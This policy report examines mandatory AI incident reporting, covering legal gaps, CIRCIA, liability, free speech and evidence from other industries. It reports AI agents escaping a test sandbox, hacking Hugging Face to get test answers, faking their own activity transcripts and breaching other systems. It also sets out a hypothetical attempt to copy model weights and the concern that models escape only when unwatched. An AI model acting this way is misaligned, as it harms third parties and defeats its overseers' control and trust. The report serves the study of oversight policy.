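| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) powers | A company acts unfairly or deceptively, for example by concealing known dangers | The FTC can take action against the company | No general duty to report incidents |

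The SEC deadline runs from when the company decides that an incident is material, not from the incident itself. If a company discovers a break-in on Monday 1 March 2027 and decides on Thursday that it is material, it has until Wednesday 10 March to disclose it.

None of these laws would require the developer to report the insulin case. A wrong dose is not a cybersecurity incident, and it doesn't expose anyone's data. The FTC could pursue the developer if it had advertised safe dosing advice or concealed a fault it knew about, but the FTC would first have to learn of the fault from someone else.

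Existing law also leaves a large gap in the reporting of what developers find in their own tests. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear obligation to publicly disclose alarming behaviour in testing if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or industry-specific trigger. When they wrote, a bill in Congress would have required reports of dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Existing law is therefore a good reason not to create a second duty for stolen customer data, but it does little to justify leaving out dangerous answers and close calls.

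### Vague terms and the long wait for CIRCIA

A company cannot comply with a reporting duty if it can't tell which events the duty covers. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) shows how hard it can be to define those events. The law will require many organisations in fields such as energy and health care to report a serious cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress set those deadlines but left CISA to define which organisations and incidents the law covers.

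- **March 2022:** CIRCIA becomes law.
- **April 2024:** CISA publishes a proposed rule and then receives hundreds of comments.
- **October 2025:** CISA misses the legal deadline for the final rule.
- **June 2026:** CISA holds extra public meetings after a funding lapse delayed them, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).
- **1 October 2026:** The final rule goes to the White House for review, which can take up to 90 days.

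The CIRCIA rule was still pending on 10 November, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). More than four and a half years after CIRCIA became law, no private hospital or power company yet had to report under it.

The definitions caused much of the argument. Under the proposed rule, an organisation must report an incident that causes any one of these effects:

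- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- significant operational disruption
- significant compromise of a third party

*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) explains that an incident may be reportable even if the affected system is not critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, might have to report an attack that shut down its payroll system while the electricity stayed on. Several people at the June town halls warned that this broad standard would flood CISA with low-value reports. CISA repeatedly asked speakers for more precise wording but did not commit to any change.

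Khan expects a similar fight over the terms "critical safety incident" and "dangerous model behavior" in OpenAI's blueprint. She argues that the definition will determine whether a federal duty captures real events "or collapses into noise or nothing".

CIRCIA covers 16 economic sectors, while Khan counts roughly five frontier AI developers. California avoided a long rulemaking by defining four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 itself, and the reporting duty took effect about three months after the governor signed the law. Three of those definitions depend on actual harm, which is easier to recognise than dangerous behaviour. The fourth covers deception that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it leaves much more to the developer's judgment. The objection that reporting duties are too vague therefore applies strongly to a duty to report "dangerous behaviour" but only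 weakly to a duty to report deaths.

Companies also object that they won't know enough after 72 hours to write a good report. CISA responds by letting them send a short report first and add information later, as the EU's Code does. This solves the problem of missing facts, but the company still has to decide within the deadline whether the incident must be reported.

Duplicate reports are a separate burden. A federal council reviewed 52 existing or proposed federal cyber-reporting requirements in 2023, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. CIRCIA excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it has already sent a substantially similar report to another federal agency on a similar timetable and that agency has agreed to share it with CISA. But Fein and colleagues note that the proposed rule did not name any existing requirement that would qualify.

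The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Outsiders could not check his claim when the rule went to the White House, because the government had not released the text.

### Reports as evidence in court

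A developer's honest account of its mistakes may help someone sue it. Thierer warned that incident reporting could expose companies to litigation, and that a proposal with this effect would be unlikely to succeed.

Jeanmarie argues that a properly designed system would reduce the legal risk. Companies have to show in court that they acted reasonably, and one that reported incidents, learned from others' reports and improved its product would have records to prove it. This is persuasive for a developer that reports the insulin fault in February and repairs it by April. If the developer reports the fault but doesn't repair it, the same report is evidence that it knew children were at risk. The developer has good reason to fear the legal consequences, but they give the public little reason to protect it.

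The EU says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but lawyers can still use the facts in it. CIRCIA gives companies much more protection. Fein and colleagues list its exemptions from public records requests, its guarantee that reporting does not waive legal privilege, and its limits on regulators' use of a report's contents for enforcement. The statute also keeps the report itself out of evidence, but not records that the company created for other purposes.

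Companies may be more willing to share information when the law protects them. The main US law on voluntary cyber information-sharing shields companies from liability for sharing threat information in the ways it permits. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators urged Congress to renew it for another 10 years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

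### Trade secrets and attackers

Incident reports may contain information that rivals or attackers could use. Some participants in the CIRCIA meetings worried less about any one report than about the whole collection, which would describe many organisations' systems, controls and unfixed weaknesses. A confidentiality clause doesn't protect the reports if the agency is hacked, so it is safer to collect less, for example by leaving out working jailbreak prompts.

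Secrecy also has a drawback. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that when organisations hide security problems, only the attackers know about them.

OpenAI's blueprint would let developers redact their public transparency reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan considers these categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She suggests that developers also file an unredacted version confidentially with a regulator, so that someone can check what they left out. The same arrangement would suit incident reports, because it would keep trade secrets from competitors without letting a developer hide the cause of an accident from the government.

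### Fixed costs and small companies

Large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. In comments to a US telecommunications agency, the R Street Institute cited a European Commission estimate that the AI Act's mandates would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 upfront, plus $71,400 a year. First-year costs would be 13% to 20% of revenue for a company with $2 million in annual revenue, but less than 0.005% for one with $10 billion. The estimate covers far more than incident reporting, which would cost much less on its own.

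Thresholds address most of this objection. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to write an incident report, and the three states' fines for failing to report apply only above a revenue threshold. Khan is more worried about audits and government evaluations, which could add costs for a startup just as it reaches the frontier.

But thresholds also exclude some dangerous products, since a small company's diabetes chatbot can hurt a child as badly as a large company's. Khan adds that a duty to report incidents would largely miss models that anyone can download, because their developers can't observe what happens after release.

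Reporting burdens careful companies, but it may also benefit them. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

### Free speech and the xAI case

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that whether a court upholds a disclosure law can depend on which standard it applies.

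| Standard | Where it applies | What the law must satisfy | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | Narrow tailoring to a compelling state interest | Laws rarely survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as advertising | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Laws can survive |
| *Zauderer* test | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without undue burden | Most laws survive |

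The main test case is xAI's lawsuit to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compels speech, forces the company to reveal trade secrets, and is unconstitutionally vague about which systems it covers and how much detail it requires, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

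On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge continues. He found that xAI had not identified its trade secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. He also found that the training data summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and said xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

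xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Free-speech advocates have not all sided with xAI. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argued in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency laws can help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

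On 18 November, xAI asked the appeals court to reverse Bernal's decision. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not published a ruling by 28 November. Legal experts fear that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine other transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

The Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions may matter more for incident reporting. In 2024 it blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risks their products pose to children. The reports on risks to children would have gone to the state confidentially, but the court still applied strict scrutiny, so confidentiality alone won't protect an incident-reporting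 law from a free-speech challenge.

The content of the reports may matter more. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A developer is reporting facts when it writes that its December model recommended an insulin dose and a girl then spent a week in intensive care, but it has to make a judgment to explain why an act of deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The regular summaries of catastrophic risk that the three states require are probably more vulnerable to legal challenge than most incident reports. A form limited to the date, the model version, the event and the injury would be the easiest to defend in court, but regulators would learn little from it about why the model failed.

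## Which events should have to be reported

Supporters of mandatory incident reporting disagree about whether developers should have to report only events that hurt someone. Some would also include near misses, and failures that happen while a company trains, tests or uses its own models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, and the main reporting laws fit the case badly.

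### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Apparently nobody had told them to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack. Some faked the transcripts of their own activity.

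Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and said that an autonomous agent had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident require harm that the breach did not cause. Arnold and Llerena examine the fourth, which covers deception. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and the faked transcripts strengthen that case. The exception for deliberate tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skills, not an attack on a real company. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to argue from a break-in that injured nobody and cost little.

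A developer would often have to investigate an event thoroughly to answer that last question. Arnold and Llerena object that the law therefore requires developers to have the information before they report, when the report is supposed to supply it. The definitions also fit badly with the law's purpose. The California Legislature wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that authorities need prompt news of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but a risk that has already killed someone is no longer emerging.

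OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report. The AI Act's list of serious incidents includes serious harm to property, but LawAI explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document is binding.

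OpenAI has been less forthcoming about other events. LawAI found that the company did not tell the AI Office about an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian government health portal. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering this breach, then emailed the government at a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised.

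### Proposals to widen California's law

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which once opposed the law, was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to it. OpenAI would count conduct as a potential serious incident if it "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would cover some near misses, but the wording otherwise fits the Hugging Face breach and little else. For example, OpenAI would not have to report a model that disabled its own monitoring inside the company.

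Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his original, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt, which supports Wiener's argument. But the event would still have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that too.

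Newsom has since moved closer to Wiener's position. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on adding loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones, to the definition. The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting but have not yet changed the law.

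### Four events under three definitions

The table below applies three definitions to the Hugging Face breach, the 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted, and two invented cases. In the first, a person dies after following a chatbot's advice. In the second, an agent tries to copy its model's weights to an outside server during a test, and a filter blocks it.

The EU column uses the rules for general-purpose models. A "yes" under the voluntary federal guidance creates no legal duty.

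| Event | EU: serious incident | California: critical safety incident | Federal guidance: control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code; doubtful under the Act's own wording | No, according to state officials | Yes; the agents broke out of their operator's controls |
| Visa forms | Probably not; none of the listed harms followed | No; nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive Anthropic to escape its controls | Probably; the model took significant actions outside its task |
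| Death after a chatbot's advice | Yes, if the model directly or indirectly led to the death | No; one death is far below the threshold for catastrophe, and the developer had not lost control | No; the chatbot answered a question and broke through no controls |
| Blocked copying of weights | Probably not, because no harm followed; the position of near misses is unclear | Usually not; it would also need deception that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe | A near miss, if the attempt created a foreseeable or imminent risk |

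None of the four events counts under all three definitions, and California's would probably miss all of them. EU law defines incidents by harm to people, so it covers the chatbot death but may miss the blocked attempt. The federal guidance defines them by whether a company controls its agents, so it covers the blocked attempt but may miss the death. A government that wants both reported will probably need two separate triggers.

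Whether an incident must be reported can also depend on which model was involved. The AI Act generally covers models that a company has put on the EU market. LawAI argues that OpenAI's unreleased model could not have triggered the duty by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol probably did trigger it, but OpenAI released that model on 9 July, when the incident was already under way. The public does not know whether the unreleased model was large enough for SB 53 to cover it. If a similar breach involved only an unreleased model, or a smaller but equally capable one, a developer could avoid reporting it on a technicality. LawAI therefore proposes requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training.

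Even that would leave gaps, because developers cannot see attacks that use downloaded copies of their models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used openly available models to power a computer worm that adapted as it spread between devices. Reports of such an attack would have to come from victims or from whoever runs the agents.

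### GovAI's proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, as well as events that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

Events before the Hugging Face breach support both changes. Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the hack. An early report could have prompted stronger containment before the agents reached another company. But a developer can't report an escape it hasn't noticed, and Newsom's order says that some agents worked undetected for months. LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 would therefore also require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

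GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. LawAI suggests keeping the evidence of an incident for five years. The faked transcripts in the Hugging Face case are another reason to keep tamper-proof logs, as the federal guidance advises.

Of GovAI's recommendations, more reliable ways to identify agents would help victims most. Hugging Face could tell that an agent had attacked it, but the public learned whose agent it was only when OpenAI came forward. A developer could, for example, attach a signed label to its agents' web traffic, though an agent that escapes its sandbox may also send traffic without the label. GovAI's other recommendations, including independent investigations and trial safe harbours, concern how to get candid reports and what should follow them.

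A developer may know at once, without further research, whether a control has failed. LawAI would require developers to report such observable events even if they did no harm: the theft of unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, or a model carrying out a cyberattack on its own. LawAI would also require them to report near misses that they themselves believe are important to public safety. This avoids punishing honest mistakes about what to report, but a developer that would rather stay silent can avoid reporting near misses by deciding that none were important.

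### Wei and Heim's seven choices

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven design choices. These choices help explain why ASRS, the aviation reporting system run by NASA, covers far more kinds of event than SB 53.

| Choice | Options | SB 53 | ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Early warning, backed by fines | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims, governments and others | Developers, and anyone else who wishes, to a state agency | Aviation workers to NASA |
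| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security | Safety |
| How far the danger got | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Known to the state, hidden from the public | Confidential, then removed |
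| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing within government and an annual summary | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database |

A "situation" is a hazard that has met the outside world but has not yet led to an incident.

ASRS can accept reports of almost any safety concern because pilots aren't penalized for misjudging what to report. A developer that misjudges what SB 53 requires could be fined, so the law needs to define reportable events much more clearly. Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and that safety researchers agree nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. A mandatory system could still follow that principle by fining developers for hiding a near miss but not for having one.

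Vague boundaries also help companies that want to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe US carmakers that lacked clear instructions about which safety documents to give the regulator. The carmakers denied that defects existed, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problem the regulator had identified. Precise wording can also let companies avoid reporting. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key.

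### How many reports an authority can read

Bloomberg Government mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. A law that required developers to report every action outside an agent's instructions would require them to report this purchase.

A state office with five analysts who each work 1,600 hours a year could handle 4,000 reports a year if they needed two hours to read each one, compare it with earlier reports and ask a follow-up question. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts when it searched its tests for break-ins. If one transcript in 100,000 contained a blocked attempt to get around a control, Anthropic would have 4,810 near misses to report. Five such developers would send about 24,000 reports, which would take the office six years to handle, and an alarming one could wait for months.

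Actual escapes are much rarer. The Governor of California's announcement refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models left a test environment and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Even if the office received 60 such reports a year and spent two full days on each, that would take only 960 hours, or three-fifths of one analyst's time. The time needed to read reports is therefore a strong reason not to require reports of every blocked attempt, but a weak reason to exempt escapes that harm nobody.

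Developers could group blocked attempts by kind, describing the first attempt of each kind and then reporting a count every quarter. If the 4,810 attempts were of 30 kinds, the office would read 30 descriptions. A developer could hide a worrying attempt by assigning it to a familiar group, so the office should be able to request a random sample from each group.

Another option is to leave near misses to voluntary sharing. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes formal incident reports from informal briefings, in which a developer might tell an agency about a new capability or early results from its own tests. Briefings suit findings that don't fit a form, but they depend on the developer's willingness to talk. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only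 when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If developers are slow to disclose completed hacks, they will probably be slower to volunteer near misses.

### Small harms that add up

Some faults do serious damage in total even though no single incident is serious. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells some people that they don't qualify for a $40 energy rebate. Few will notice, and hardly any will complain. The developer checks a random sample of 2,000 conversations about the rebate and finds the mistake in 100, or 5%. If 10 million people have asked about the rebate and believed the answer, about 500,000 have lost a total of $20 million. Allowing for chance in the sample, the loss is between roughly $16 million and $24 million.

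None of the three definitions clearly covers this fault. California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, and no agent escaped anyone's control. The EU's rules for high-risk systems include "widespread infringements", but a wrong answer about a rebate may not break EU law.

Discrimination can be just as hard to see, because a job applicant sees one rejection and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Wei and Heim found that most safety reporting systems give people no way to report violations of rights, perhaps because people, rather than technical systems, caused most such violations in the past.

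Better incident forms won't help much here, because no single event looks important. Regular figures on performance by group would reveal more. A law could also require a report based on total harm, for example when a known fault has probably cost users more than $10 million. The rebate fault would qualify even at the low end of the estimate. The law would also have to make developers check samples of conversations regularly, because otherwise they could avoid reporting faults by never looking for them.

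These reports need not go to the office that handles escaped agents. In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, national systems tend to focus on severe incidents and those with lessons for everyone, while local or specialised systems are better suited to smaller ones. A consumer protection agency would be a sensible place to report the rebate fault.

### A one-year trial

The case for mandatory reporting is currently strongest for escapes and stolen weights, whether or not they cause harm, because these events are serious, easy to recognise and rare. It is much less clear whether authorities should also require reports of blocked attempts. Nobody has published figures on how often authorities would learn something useful from them.

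A one-year trial could provide those figures, and New York's new office may be able to run one under its existing powers. Developers would report escapes and blocked attempts separately. For each category, the office would publish the number of reports, the hours its staff spent on them and the number of useful findings. It should define "useful" in advance. A finding could count if the office had not already learned of the problem elsewhere and if it led a developer to change a safeguard or the office to warn another company.

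The office would also need to check for missing reports. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a July 2026 post about a federal bill, points out that the number of reported escapes can fall because models have stopped trying to escape or because they try only when nobody is watching. An outside evaluator could search a random sample of each developer's transcripts for unreported events, though the evaluator might also miss attempts that a model hides well.

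Suppose 60 reports of escapes take 960 hours and produce 15 useful findings, while 4,000 reports of blocked attempts take 8,000 hours and produce 10. Each useful finding then takes 64 hours for escapes and 800 for blocked attempts, so New York should keep the duty to report escapes and accept only grouped reports of blocked attempts. If the blocked attempts instead produced 200 useful findings, at 40 hours each, the state would have good reason to require individual reports and hire more analysts.

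## Whether incident reporting reduces harm

A report can lead a developer to change a safeguard without preventing a single injury. Arguments for incident reporting often combine three claims that need different evidence:

1. Reporting reveals problems that developers or authorities would otherwise miss.
2. Companies fix those problems.
3. Fewer people get hurt as a result.

In the insulin case, the father's complaint would support the first claim if the developer did not already know about the fault. A retrained chatbot that asks about recent injections would support the second claim. The third claim would need evidence that fewer children had dangerously low blood sugar, with a similar number of families asking the chatbot about doses. The repair might not reduce these cases if most parents had already stopped trusting the chatbot's doses, or if they switched to a rival chatbot with the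 same fault.

Bommasani and colleagues relied mainly on the first claim when they recommended adverse-event reporting to California.

### Twice the reports, less harm

The number of reports can rise even when harm falls. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people in a year and 5% of them report it, so the developer receives 50 reports. The developer then makes the chatbot safer and adds a clearer reporting button. The next year the chatbot harms 800 people and 12.5% of them report it, so the developer receives 100 reports.

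The number of cases of harm equals the number of reports divided by the share of cases that people report. A developer can't calculate that share from the reports alone, but it can estimate the share by comparing them with a second source, such as its logs. Suppose that in the second year it searches its logs and finds 200 of the harmed users, 25 of whom (12.5%) had complained. If the same share of all harmed users complained, then 100 complaints correspond to 100 / 0.125 = 800 harmed users.

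The estimate is too low if complaints and log searches both tend to catch the most obvious cases, and too high if they catch different kinds. Hospitals seem to have the second problem. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* found little overlap between the events that staff and patients reported, and the two groups together missed many events that were in the records. The estimate of 800 could also easily be off by 30% by chance, because only 25 people appear in both the complaints and the log searches. An error of that size is enough to hide the improvement.

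Reporting rates can change far more than in this example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created MedSun, a network of hospitals, to overcome under-reporting of problems with medical devices. The FDA had been receiving 0.045 reports per hospital, but hospitals in the network sent about 7.5 each per year, according to a follow-up to *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. The reporting rate was more than 150 times as high, but this does not mean that the devices had become that much more dangerous.

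### Breach notices and identity theft

The 50 US states passed breach-notification laws in different years between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They used reports that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. In a draft, they estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a range of 1.7% to 9.8%. They found no sign that stricter laws worked better.

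The study's main weakness is that it measured harm by counting reports. If a law made people better at recognising identity theft, reports could rise even as theft fell. Romanosky and colleagues adjusted for newspaper coverage of identity theft, and the result held. They did not use the number of known breaches as their measure, because companies disclosed many breaches only once the law required it.

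*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) counted breaches and found no decrease in their number or size. Better disclosure could have hidden a decrease in breaches, but it does not as easily explain why the study also found no decrease in the misuse of stolen data over the longer term.

The details of the laws may explain some of the disagreement. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state with a weighted mix of other states and estimated the effects of different provisions separately. Basic duties to notify consumers reduced reports of identity theft by roughly 3% to 5%, and requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%. Laws that made companies disclose even low-risk breaches increased identity theft reports by about 5%.

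These results support sending serious incidents to an authority and leaving out trivial ones. But states that required notice to a regulator may also have tightened data security in other ways, and the outcome measured is again the number of reports. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the effectiveness of these laws as "far from settled".

The effects may be small partly because people rarely act on the notices. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people eligible for free credit monitoring used it.

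### Millions of device reports

Medical devices have a longer record of mandatory reporting. GAO's *Underreporting of Medical-Device Problems* describes a national survey of hospitals about ten kinds of device, which found that 99% of the problems, including some that could or did cause injury, never reached the FDA. Congress passed a stronger reporting law in 1990. Over the next four fiscal years, manufacturers sent almost four times as many reports as in the previous four.

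The extra reports did not reliably lead to fixes. GAO concluded that the FDA did not systematically ensure that reported problems received prompt attention and proper resolution, so the reporting system was failing to give early warning. It recommended that the FDA keep reliable statistics on how long it took to act on a report. The FDA improved its database and began flagging urgent reports, but said it had no plans to compile those statistics.

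Medical device manufacturers have 30 days to report a death, serious injury or malfunction after they learn of it. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. About 71% arrived on time and 14% arrived late, including reports of 1,004 deaths. The other 15% had missing or invalid dates, so it is unknown whether they were on time. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Products with many late reports included infusion pumps and glucose monitors, which patients depend on.

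The researchers could not determine whether the delays hurt anyone. Still, the delays were concentrated among three companies, so a regulator with too few staff to audit every manufacturer could use such data to decide which to audit first.

Hospital staff also leave many problems unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys in which about 45% of health professionals said they had encountered an adverse event involving a device, and about 17% said they had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely, so these averages are rough.

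Under-reporting makes the figures for AI medical devices hard to interpret. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice. For example, a doctor is less likely to notice that software has missed a tumour than that a pump has stopped. More devices had been recalled than had reported adverse events, so companies or the FDA must have learned of some faults in another way. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well the FDA's database captures problems specific to AI.

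### Public and confidential reports to hospitals

A Wisconsin study came close to testing whether performance reports work better when they are public or confidential. In 2001, an employers' group published ratings of 24 hospitals based on deaths and complications. Researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a confidential report on their own performance or no report.

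Nine months later, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler asked hospitals which of seven measures they were taking to improve obstetric care (*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, 2003). Hospitals in the public report were taking an average of 3.4 measures, compared with 2.5 for those with confidential reports and 2.0 for those with no report.

*Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) gives patients' results after two years. Of the eight hospitals in the public report that started with worse-than-expected obstetric results, only one still had them. Among hospitals that started with similarly poor results, about two-thirds of those with confidential reports still had worse-than-expected results, as did almost as many of those with no report.

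This is better evidence than most, because it measures what happened to patients. But the researchers did not choose the 24 hospitals in the public group at random, and the comparison of poor performers covers only 35 hospitals. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospital size, the public and confidential groups both improved more than the group with no report but no longer differed from each other, mostly because of one large hospital. Without that hospital, the public group again improved more than the confidential group.

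Patients did not move to better-rated hospitals. The hospitals in the public report expected the report to affect their reputation but not their market share, and concern for reputation seems to have driven much of the improvement. If AI developers respond similarly, published safety figures could be useful even if few customers switch chatbots because of them.

NEJM Clinician summarises a later review of 45 studies of public reporting. Eleven of the studies suggested that public reporting led hospitals to work on improving care, but the evidence on clinical outcomes was mixed.

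### Pollution figures and press releases

The US Toxics Release Inventory makes factories report how much of certain chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Hamilton, which found that companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.3%, or $4.1 million per company, on the day of the first disclosure. In a later study, Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions most.

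However, the companies measured their own emissions. Government air monitors did not always show drops as large as the companies reported, and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid had statistical patterns that suggested inaccuracy. An AI developer that reports its own incidents could likewise appear to improve by counting fewer of them.

Workplaces provide stronger evidence that publicity reduces injuries. In 2009, the US agency for workplace safety began issuing press releases about employers that had broken its rules, using a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) isolated the effect of publicity by comparing cases just above and below the cutoff, which were similar. After a press release about one workplace, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. The agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance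 as much as one press release did.

Johnson's study is unusually relevant because it shows that injuries fell at employers the press releases did not name. But injuries fell only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association, probably because employers feared a costly response from workers. A pharmacy chain may be able to put similar pressure on an AI developer, but a parent using a free chatbot cannot. The press releases also described violations that government inspectors had found, so the study offers little support for relying on companies' confidential reports about themselves.

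### Crashes without mileage

The closest precedent for mandatory AI incident reporting concerns cars. In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order requiring manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. The order also covered driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. Reports included the vehicle, the place, the conditions, any injuries and a description of what happened.

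A June 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. It also removed the duty to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and it set a $1,000 damage threshold for minor crashes of automated vehicles. Report totals would therefore fall after the amendment even if the cars crashed just as often.

Such counts can easily mislead. In the first published figures, 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes reported in about ten months involved Teslas. Tesla had many cars using these systems, and its cars could send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers had to wait for a customer to complain. The order did not require companies to report how far their vehicles had driven, so nobody could calculate comparable crash rates from the reports alone.

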